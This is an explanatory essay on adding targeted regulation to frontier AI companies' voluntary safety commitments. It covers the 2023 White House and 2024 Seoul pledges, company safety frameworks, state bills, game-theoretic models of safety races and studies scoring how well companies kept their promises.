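# Targeted regulation alongside voluntary AI safety commitments

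## What does it mean to add targeted rules to voluntary safety commitments?

Policy writers use the term "frontier developers" for the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, such companies have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish some of what they find. These promises are usually called voluntary commitments because no AI-specific law required the companies to make or keep them.

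Targeted regulation, sometimes called selective regulation, would make some of those promises legally binding. A targeted law applies to a few developers, covers a few severe risks and imposes a few duties, most of which the companies say they already carry out. It is much narrower than a general AI statute, which would also cover the software that banks, schools and employers use. It goes further than self-regulation, in which an industry writes and applies its own rules.

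"Voluntary" is slightly misleading, because ordinary law applies to AI whether or not a company has promised anything. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025) gives the example of a political consultant who cloned President Biden's voice for calls to New Hampshire voters. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 telephone law. Wildeford also points out that a court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what comparable companies do. If enough developers adopt a safety practice, a victim's lawyers can cite it against a developer that skipped it. But a negligence suit is only possible after someone has been harmed, and supporters of targeted rules want duties that apply before then.

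### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had made the same eight promises. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws) test whether new models could help with weapons or hacking, or copy themselves. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would protect unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copied them could run the model. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not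 do. The last two promises were to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Both are so broad that it is hard to imagine a company clearly breaking them.

In the White House's full text, promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they accepted from the start that law might replace the commitments.

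Ten months later, at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a narrower and more exact set of promises. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one triggers. The signatories agreed to state the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose that level, and describe the measures that would keep their models below it. If no measure could do so, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

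That is a strong promise, but the same document lets the companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and lets them withhold commercially sensitive details. It provides for no inspector and no penalty. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment but called for other regulatory measures to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, welcomed it as a foundation for domestic regulation.

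METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. Most of these frameworks use an if-then rule. OpenAI's, for example, defines "High" capability in biology and chemistry as the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks define such capability levels, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve include provisions for updating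 the framework.

### How a rule can be selective

A legislator who wants to back these frameworks with law has to decide whom the law covers, which risks it covers, and what it requires. A bill can be narrow on one of these and broad on another.

Most proposals cover only developers above a threshold of training computation or revenue. Drafters measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while it trains a model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its earlier *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million. A developer with $200 million in AI revenue and a modest research budget could have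 been covered by the earlier proposal but would not be covered by the later one. Nobody can derive the right figure from first principles, and computation is an imperfect measure of danger. Anthropic concedes that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense.

A law can also bind companies other than developers. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on auditors and on firms that supply computing power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes these duties in its comparison of nine state bills, international texts and industry proposals.

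CSIS found that all the American bills in its comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system carries out with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over the system itself. The bills set a very high threshold for harm, somewhere above 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European Union's rules for the most capable models also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Under the American approach, a model that treated job applicants unfairly, no matter how many, would fall under other laws.

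The sharpest disagreement is over what the law should require. A statute can prescribe technical methods, as SB 1047 did when it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this "kill switch". The alternative is to make developers disclose what they do and let others check. Anthropic argued for disclosure in 2025 because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months, so a test written into a statute could be obsolete before a court applied it. This is a good argument against naming tests in law, but it does not establish that disclosure is enough, since someone who reads a published framework learns what a company says it does and may still not know whether the company does it well, or at all.

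An independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its framework or a legal standard, is meant to address part of that worry without dictating methods. Legislators have not agreed on whether to require one. A bill Illinois approved in 2026 requires outside evaluation, while California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used it.

A targeted rule can still be severe. Anthropic's 2026 proposal covers few companies and four categories of risk, but one of its options for legislators is an agency that could stop a company from releasing more models until it had corrected its violations.

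### Frameworks as a prototype for law

Anthropic, which such rules would bind, made its first full case for them in October 2024 in *The case for targeted regulation*. The post starts from the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023. The policy ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, so a model without such capabilities faces little extra work, and Anthropic revises the policy as it learns. The post calls policies of this kind a "prototype" for regulation. The idea is that a company tests procedures on itself and finds out which are workable, and legislators then require something similar of every company at the frontier.

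Anthropic named three elements that a law would need, the first of which is transparency. Outsiders could not verify whether a company followed its framework or how its tests had come out. The law would therefore need to make companies publish the framework and, for each new generation of models, risk evaluations, with some mechanism to verify that both are accurate.

A company could meet a publication requirement with a weak framework, so the second element is incentives for better practice. A regulator might name the threats that every framework must address and leave the details to the company, or it might set the standard that a framework has to meet. Governments could also compare frameworks and hold companies to account when theirs fall well below the best. Anthropic said it was unsure which mechanism would work.

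The third element is simplicity and focus, which Anthropic wanted partly for political reasons. It feared that catastrophe prevention would suffer if people came to associate it with burdensome or illogical rules. Simplicity is in some tension with the demand for incentives, and the post does not resolve this. The law stops being simple once an official has to judge whether a framework is good enough, because it then needs criteria, procedures and probably appeals.

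The evidence that companies can follow such policies and stay competitive was also thin, because it came from a year of Anthropic's own experience, which the company reported without figures. And a law modelled on a company's existing practice costs that company less than it costs a rival that has to start from nothing. Both points are reasons to look for support from people with less at stake, though neither makes the argument wrong.

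Anthropic wanted governments to act within eighteen months, by April 2026. It preferred a federal law and regarded state laws as a backstop. California and New York enacted statutes in that time, but Congress did not. Anthropic has since taken a stricter position. In its 2026 framework, it calls transparency alone "not sufficient" and asks for mandatory outside evaluation, with penalties that increase with a company's revenue.

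A year before Anthropic's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine the idea of these frameworks, argued that they cannot replace regulation (Christiano, 2023, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*). He thought that some developers would probably never adopt them, and that those that did were unlikely to face adequate oversight. He added that the public should demand more safety than developers will volunteer. He guessed that a very good framework, effectively implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, but thought the remaining risk could still be far too high, since a private company that causes a 1% risk of human extinction is hardly "responsible".

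Christiano still supported voluntary frameworks because he thought they make good regulation more likely. In his view, they inform legislators about existing practice, develop procedures that many forms of regulation would need, and lend legitimacy to the idea that serious precautions may be necessary. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had believed that the frameworks made good regulation less likely. One reader who replied to the post did believe this, and called the frameworks "safety-washing" that supports regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated companies instead of the public.

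Later events fit both accounts. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Christiano can point out that frameworks quickly led to statutes. His critic can reply that legislators didn't dare require more than companies were already doing. No one knows what legislators would have done without frameworks to copy, so we can't tell which account is right. Christiano said that he was no expert on policy and that he had advocated frameworks mostly where the likely alternative was less action.

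### From promise to penalty

OpenAI's commitment on biology illustrates how a rule can turn a promise into a duty. The company's framework says it will assess whether a new model could help novices create a known biological threat, and will hold the model back if it could and the safeguards fall short. If the commitment is purely voluntary, OpenAI could skip the assessment, or quietly drop it, and face mainly bad press.

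California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, took effect on 1 January 2026. As quoted by METR, it requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If OpenAI published its biology test under this law and then released a model without running it, the company would break state law as well as its own commitment, and California's attorney general could sue for a civil penalty.

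But OpenAI, not California, chose the test, and OpenAI also decides how hard to look for the dangerous ability and how much protection is enough. It can revise the framework too. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, found commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether the companies had kept them. If a law requires a company to keep a vague commitment, the legal duty is vague too, which is why Anthropic's second element, the incentive to write a better framework, matters so much.

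People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do, and they fall roughly into four camps. The first wants targeted rules to complement company promises. OpenAI now shares this view to the extent that it has published a blueprint for a federal framework with evaluations and third-party audits, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines. The second camp, which includes the Trump administration, prefers self-regulation under existing law. In September 2026 the administration secured a new set of voluntary commitments from six companies, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). The third fears that rules will entrench the leading companies because newcomers will not be able to afford to comply. The fourth wants stronger government powers because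 it thinks disclosure and audits leave too much to the companies, whose frameworks have only "weak teeth" according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants mandatory testing and a government able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

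## Why would a company want rules that bind it along with its rivals?

Amodei is asking for a power that a government could use against his own company, and OpenAI's blueprint would open OpenAI to outside audits. The usual explanation is that safety work takes time and money, so a company that does it alone may lose customers to a rival that skips it. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all behaved well but each has a reason not to. A law that makes both companies do the work removes the disadvantage of doing it alone. A small example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where it fails.

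### A game with two companies

Companies A and B are developing similar AI models. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to do its safety work in full or cut it and release sooner. If only one company cuts safety work, it reaches customers first and takes most of the market. If both do, neither gets ahead, and both end up with less reliable products.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety work |
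|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 5 |
| **A cuts safety work** | A earns 5, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 5 by cutting and 3 by being careful. If B cuts, A earns 2 by cutting and 1 by being careful. So A earns more by cutting whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both cut and each earns 2, when each would have earned 3 if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Both may sincerely prefer that both be careful, but a promise alone doesn't secure that outcome, because each company earns more by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

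Now suppose a law fines companies that cut. A company will care about the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. A 50% chance of a fine of 4 gives an expected penalty of 2, and so does a 10% chance of a fine of 20. The expected penalty comes off every payoff from cutting:

- If B is careful, A compares 5 minus the penalty with 3, so care is better once the penalty exceeds 2.
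- If B cuts, A compares 2 minus the penalty with 1, so care is better once the penalty exceeds 1.

If the fine is above 2, each company does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so both are careful, each earns 3, and neither pays the fine. If it is below 1, cutting still earns more whatever the rival does, so both companies cut and pay the fine.

If the penalty is between 1 and 2, each company wants to cut if its rival is careful and to be careful if its rival cuts, so the stable outcome is that one cuts and the other doesn't. With a penalty of 1.5, the company that cuts earns 3.5 and the careful one earns 1. Without a law, both would have cut, and the company that is now careful would have earned 2. A penalty that is too small can therefore leave the company that obeys worse off than no penalty would.

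The same thing happens when a law is strong but covers only one of the two. Say the expected penalty is 2.5 and applies to A alone, perhaps because B falls below the law's threshold or trains its models in another country. A is careful, since cutting would earn it at most 2.5. B cuts and earns 5, which leaves A with 1. A therefore earns 2 with no law, 3 with a law that covers both companies and 1 with a law that covers only A. It can campaign for a rule that binds everyone at the frontier and oppose the same rule when it binds A alone, without contradicting itself. The rule doesn't have to cover every developer, though, because exempting a small company does A no harm if that company could not take A's customers by cutting.

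A company that would have been careful anyway has even more to gain from a law that covers both companies. It earns 1 against a rival that cuts safety work, and the law would raise this to 3 while requiring almost no extra work from it. Anthropic presents its own position in roughly this way. But A would earn the most, 5, under a law that bound only B. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives, since it could be hoping for rules that treat companies equally or for rules that favor it.

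The table also leaves out the public. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a price war is a collective action problem too. The companies would all earn more if they stopped, but customers benefit from the lower prices. So a rule that both companies want isn't necessarily good for anyone else. Competition on safety differs from a price war because cutting safety can harm outsiders.

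### How much does it pay to be first?

Askell and colleagues, all three of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, give the general form of this game. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival being careful. The company should be careful if

*p* × (payoff when both are careful) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff when careful alone)

is greater than

*p* × (payoff when cutting alone) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff when both cut).

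With the numbers in the table, care is worth 1 + 2*p* and cutting corners is worth 2 + 3*p*, so cutting is better however much a company trusts its rival to be careful. From this inequality, Askell and colleagues derive five things that favour care: more trust, a bigger gain when both are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from cutting alone, and a worse result when everyone cuts. Fines change the last two, because they reduce what a company gets by cutting whether or not its rival also cuts.

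Trust in a rival can also make a company less careful. With an expected penalty of 1.5, care is the better choice only if *p* is below one half, so a company that becomes more confident in its rival has more reason to cut corners. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote, for games in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Promises and weak fines therefore don't necessarily reinforce each other, since a public promise that reassures a competitor could tempt it to cut corners when the fine is weak.

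All of this assumes a large reward for being first, which Askell and colleagues admit may be false. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other technologies find that this advantage often outweighs the leader's. If cutting corners alone earns 2.5 instead of 5, care is the better choice when the rival is careful (3 against 2.5), and cutting corners is better only when the rival does too. Each company then needs to be only fairly sure that the other will be careful, with *p* above two thirds. A credible promise might be enough to reassure them, and an expected penalty of just over 1 would make care the better choice whatever the rival does.

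The reward for a few months' lead is probably the most important number in the example, and nobody has measured it for frontier AI. People who think it is modest can reasonably expect voluntary commitments to hold up, but those who think it is enormous should expect the commitments to fail once they become expensive to keep.

Companies have other reasons to be careful, since customers may avoid unsafe products and victims can sue. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the people it harms may not be customers at all. A lawsuit can't take more than a company has, so a company may spend too little on preventing a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets. Askell and colleagues are also wary of regulation. A regulator that can't measure the risk may be too strict or too lenient,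 and AI companies can move to another country fairly easily.

### Racing to build the first powerful AI

Real companies choose how much safety work to do, and more than two of them compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

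In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering its safety level a little makes a team more likely to win and also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance when

safety level = upper limit of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With an upper limit of 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, an 80% chance. If the two teams have only half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

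In this version of the model, every team picks the same safety level, so the most capable team wins, just as it would if they all took full precautions. The teams run a huge risk, and none of them gains an advantage from it. A rule that raised everyone's safety level equally would not change who wins, which is a good argument for binding all of them. This argument is an inference from the model, which does not include a regulator. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements to avoid the race to the bottom.

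The model's most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have full enmity and the upper limit of capability is raised to 2, so that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. The risk is then zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. The risk rises because a leader that can see a rival close behind lowers its precautions to stay in front.

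That complicates the case for laws that require disclosure, because a published evaluation of a new AI system reveals its capabilities. However, the teams in this model learn only about each other's capability, not their conduct. Askell and colleagues expect openness about safety practices to help, because a company that can see its rival being careful is less afraid of being undercut. A law that makes companies publish both their safety procedures and their test results may have both effects, and neither model shows which effect would be larger. A legislator could limit the harm by letting companies send the most revealing results to a regulator and publish the rest.

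More teams usually mean more danger in this model, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

### When sanctions do harm

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his co-authors have studied how regulation affects such a race in a series of papers. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes the first of these models, in which 100 developers meet in pairs and race through rounds of development towards a large prize.

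A developer that plays SAFE pays a cost in each round and moves at normal speed. One that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move.

When the prize is large and close, it far outweighs the costs and earnings along the way, so the main results need only simple arithmetic. If the prize is worth 1, two safe developers split it and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers also split it but work 1.5 times as fast, so each gets 0.75 over the same amount of time if there is no disaster. Safe development is better for the pair if 0.5 is more than 0.75 × (1 − risk), which is true when the risk of disaster is above 33%.

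Whether safe conduct spreads is a separate question, which depends on how developers do against both safe and unsafe opponents. A safe developer gets 0.5 against another safe one and almost nothing against an unsafe one, because the unsafe one wins the race. An unsafe developer gets 1.5 against a safe opponent and 0.75 against another unsafe one, and the total of 2.25 is multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Safe conduct tends to spread only if 0.5 is more than 2.25 × (1 − risk), which requires a risk of disaster above 78%.

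| Risk of disaster | Which conduct spreads | Which conduct earns developers more on average |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Only the middle range, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, resembles the two-company game. With five teams in each race, this zone extends up to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins. Below 33%, a regulator that forces everyone to be safe lowers the developers' average earnings. When Han and colleagues ran the model with a prize far in the future, safe conduct usually prevailed without intervention, and at low levels of risk the developers would have earned more if somebody had encouraged them to take chances.

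The model includes a simple form of enforcement, in which an unsafe developer has some chance each round of being discovered by others and losing that round's earnings. In a short race this changes nothing, even if the developer also loses its earnings from later rounds, because the prize is so much larger. As in the penalty condition, a fine has to be compared with what a company gains by cutting corners. The result also suggests that delaying a release might deter a company that would willingly pay a fine, since delay puts the prize at risk.

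Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) tested that kind of sanction in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their model, safe developers could slow down unsafe ones by giving up some of their own speed. This reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, even when the punishment was not especially efficient. But when punishing slowed the punisher only a little and the offender a lot, it also suppressed risk-taking at risks below 33%, where risk-taking benefited the population as a whole, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards that sped up safe developers did not have this side effect, though they were mostly weaker than punishment in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues recommend sanctions when a technology is known to be dangerous and rewards when its risk is unknown.

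The models give the odd result that a technology with a 30% chance of disaster is best left alone because they define "welfare" as the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues also tested disasters that hurt the other developers in the race, and in a short race the boundaries stayed where they were. But the models leave out any losses to people outside the race.

Suppose a disaster does outsiders harm worth nine times the prize. Safe development then becomes better for society at a risk of about 3% instead of 33%. Developers don't bear that harm, so safe conduct still spreads among them only once the risk reaches 78%, and the dilemma zone now runs from about 3% to 78%. The over-regulation result is therefore a fair warning about rules for failures that mainly hurt the company responsible, such as a product that flops, but it applies much less to the biological weapons and large cyberattacks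 that targeted laws are meant to prevent.

### Pledges with sanctions behind them

Regulators rarely know how risky a new technology is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a scheme meant to work without that knowledge. Before each race, the two developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement holds only if both sign. If a developer signs and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign can take any risk without sanction.

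In this version, developers can sign and comply, sign and cheat, or stay out and be either safe or unsafe. When partners enforce the agreement, some signers also punish cheats. In the simulations, unsafe developers that never sign prevail when the risk is low. Signers that punish cheats prevail in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and at higher levels of risk most developers are safe without signing. Safe conduct therefore becomes common roughly where it is beneficial, and the low-risk zone is not over-regulated. Enforcement by an institution gives similar results, although a milder sanction increases safety less in the dilemma zone.

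Signers develop safely only with other signers and cut corners against anyone else, so an unsafe developer that stays out gains no lead over them. It earns 0.75 × (1 − risk) whether it meets a signer or another unsafe outsider, while two signers earn 0.5 each. Between these two kinds of developer, signing earns more when the risk is above 33%, the same threshold above which safe development is better for the pair. Officials don't have to estimate the risk, because the developers' own earnings determine whether they sign.

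The paper's pledges are voluntary only until a developer signs, after which cheating can be punished. If the sanction were zero, a developer that signed and cheated would earn what an unsafe developer earns in the original model, apart from any small cost of signing, and the dilemma would return. Even with sanctions, Han and colleagues found that some signers cheated when punishment was inefficient. The result therefore supports promises only when they have penalties attached, unlike those the companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Someone defending self-regulation might still cite the paper, because its title could suggest that voluntary commitments are an alternative to enforcement.

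Han and colleagues' model doesn't straightforwardly support the new state laws either. In the model, a company could decline to sign a commitment and take risks freely. California requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it, but each company writes its own and can promise so little that it is almost as free as one that didn't sign. The law lies somewhere between punishing all unsafe conduct and punishing broken promises, and the model includes nothing quite like it.

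In the model, outsiders are disciplined by the threat that signatories will be careful only towards one another. Actual pledges such as the Seoul commitments also lack this feature, and it would be alarming if they had it. A company that refuses to sign can therefore benefit from its rivals' caution while cutting corners itself. This is one reason to prefer a law that covers all the serious competitors, even if one accepts everything in the model.

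Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares a race with no sanctions, one with sanctions for all unsafe conduct, and one with sanctions only for broken pledges, and finds that the last produces the best results. He also reports that private and collective interests conflict considerably less when a few developers have many more connections and much more influence than the rest. The AI industry arguably has this structure, which would weaken the case for intervention. But Han notes that these models treat developers as either fully safe or fully unsafe, and that the combined effect of pledges and networks still needs study.

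### What the models leave out

In Han's models, the risk of disaster is fixed, and developers learn which conduct succeeds by watching others over many races. Frontier companies have no such record to learn from. If a catastrophe is rare, nearly every company that skips precautions will appear to have been right, and its competitors will copy it. Companies also sincerely disagree about which precautions matter. A developer that thinks a test is pointless will consider it sensible to skip and won't expect an accident to result. Askell and colleagues observe that such differences make cooperation harder, because the cautious company expects the confident one to race ahead.

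The models also assume that everyone can tell careful conduct from careless conduct. In practice, much of what a company does before a release is invisible from outside, and a vague framework may leave even an inspector unsure whether the company broke it. Suppose that in the two-company game the fine is 10 and a company that cuts has a 30% chance of getting it. The expected penalty is 3, which is above the 2 that makes care the better choice. But if inspectors also wrongly fine careful companies 15% of the time, a careful company expects to pay 1.5, and cutting adds only another 1.5. That is less than 2, so one company will cut again. A clearer rule or a better audit can therefore deter cutting as much as a larger fine.

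The best theoretical case for self-regulation, however, is that reputation can keep companies careful without government involvement. Companies meet repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues point out that repeated games are easier to solve than a single encounter. Suppose A and B play the original game every year with no law, and each threatens to cut forever if the other cuts once. A company that cuts gains 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). Staying careful is worth it if the company values next year's earnings at least two thirds as much as this year's.

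Reputation works only if each company can see what the other did and expects a long future in which to retaliate. Some developers in Han and colleagues' model retaliate more mildly, by copying their opponent's last move. In a short race, they did not change the level of risk at which safe conduct spreads, because an unsafe opponent gets ahead of them in the first round and that lead is enough to win the whole prize. Reputation should therefore work better in a long contest for customers than in a short race to a decisive breakthrough. Which of these the AI industry resembles is still in dispute.

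Finally, the models have one prize in one market, whereas AI companies compete for business customers, consumers, investors and researchers, often in several countries. A bank may pay extra for a careful supplier, and a premium of more than 2 would have the same effect in the two-company game as an expected penalty of more than 2. Consumers who want the newest chatbot may pay nothing extra. So care could be profitable in one part of a company's business and costly in another, even though both parts use the same underlying AI model.

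## How well have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

If the two-company game is roughly right, companies should keep promises that are easy to keep or help them sell products, and weaken promises that could delay a release. Most of the record up to early 2026 fits that prediction. The record fits less well after July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training or testing.

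### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. xAI never signed. The study turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to red-team models, for example, became three questions: whether a company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests cover every risk on the White House's list. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the question asked. Leaks, press reports and anything published after 2024 did not count.

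Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 76%. They would have agreed on about half by tossing coins, so the wording of the commitments left a lot of room for judgment. The whole team discussed and settled the disputed cases.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each commitment vary much more than the overall figure suggests:

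| Commitment | All 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
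| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The 92% is inflated because companies that make no sound or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The average for model weights is also uncertain, since it is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results, though it is the lowest average either way. Palantir's score accounts for the exact difference. The company is among the eleven with zero in the text but has full marks in the score table.

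A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason to keep the details secret. Some promises also made little sense for some signatories, such as protecting weights at a company that hardly develops models. But Wang and colleagues note that for every question about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the need for secrecy can't fully excuse the companies that published nothing.

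Scores can be too high as well. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. The companies assessed themselves even more generously. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

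Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, so their study can't separate what companies did because of their promises from what they would have done anyway. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since a company selling a model wants customers to know its abilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September, and the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

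### Scoring the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a framework exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the research group SaferAI, found that twelve companies had published one and that six signatories, a third of these eighteen companies, had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

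SaferAI then scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company finds risks, how it decides which risks are too great, what it does to reduce them, and who makes and checks the decisions. SaferAI scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving a firm commitment more than a phrase such as "we may consider".

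| Part of the framework | Median company | Best company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

For the last column, SaferAI took the highest score that any company earned on each criterion and added these scores up with the usual weights. This gives the score of a hypothetical company that adopts the best of every company's published practices, including G42's yearly external audits, OpenAI's board committee with power over management's decisions, and Anthropic's protections for employees who report violations. That company would score 54%, three times as high as the median company.

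Even this imaginary company would do badly at deciding how much risk is too much. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but neither OpenAI nor any other company says what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a company's safeguards are strong enough by its own standard. For governance, by contrast, an AI company could now adopt the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear plants have had for decades.

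The 54% figure holds only if these practices would work together in one company. Sixteen of the 65 top scores come from companies outside the five frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Some of those sixteen scores may reflect companies that find it easy to promise a lot because nobody presses them to keep those promises. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

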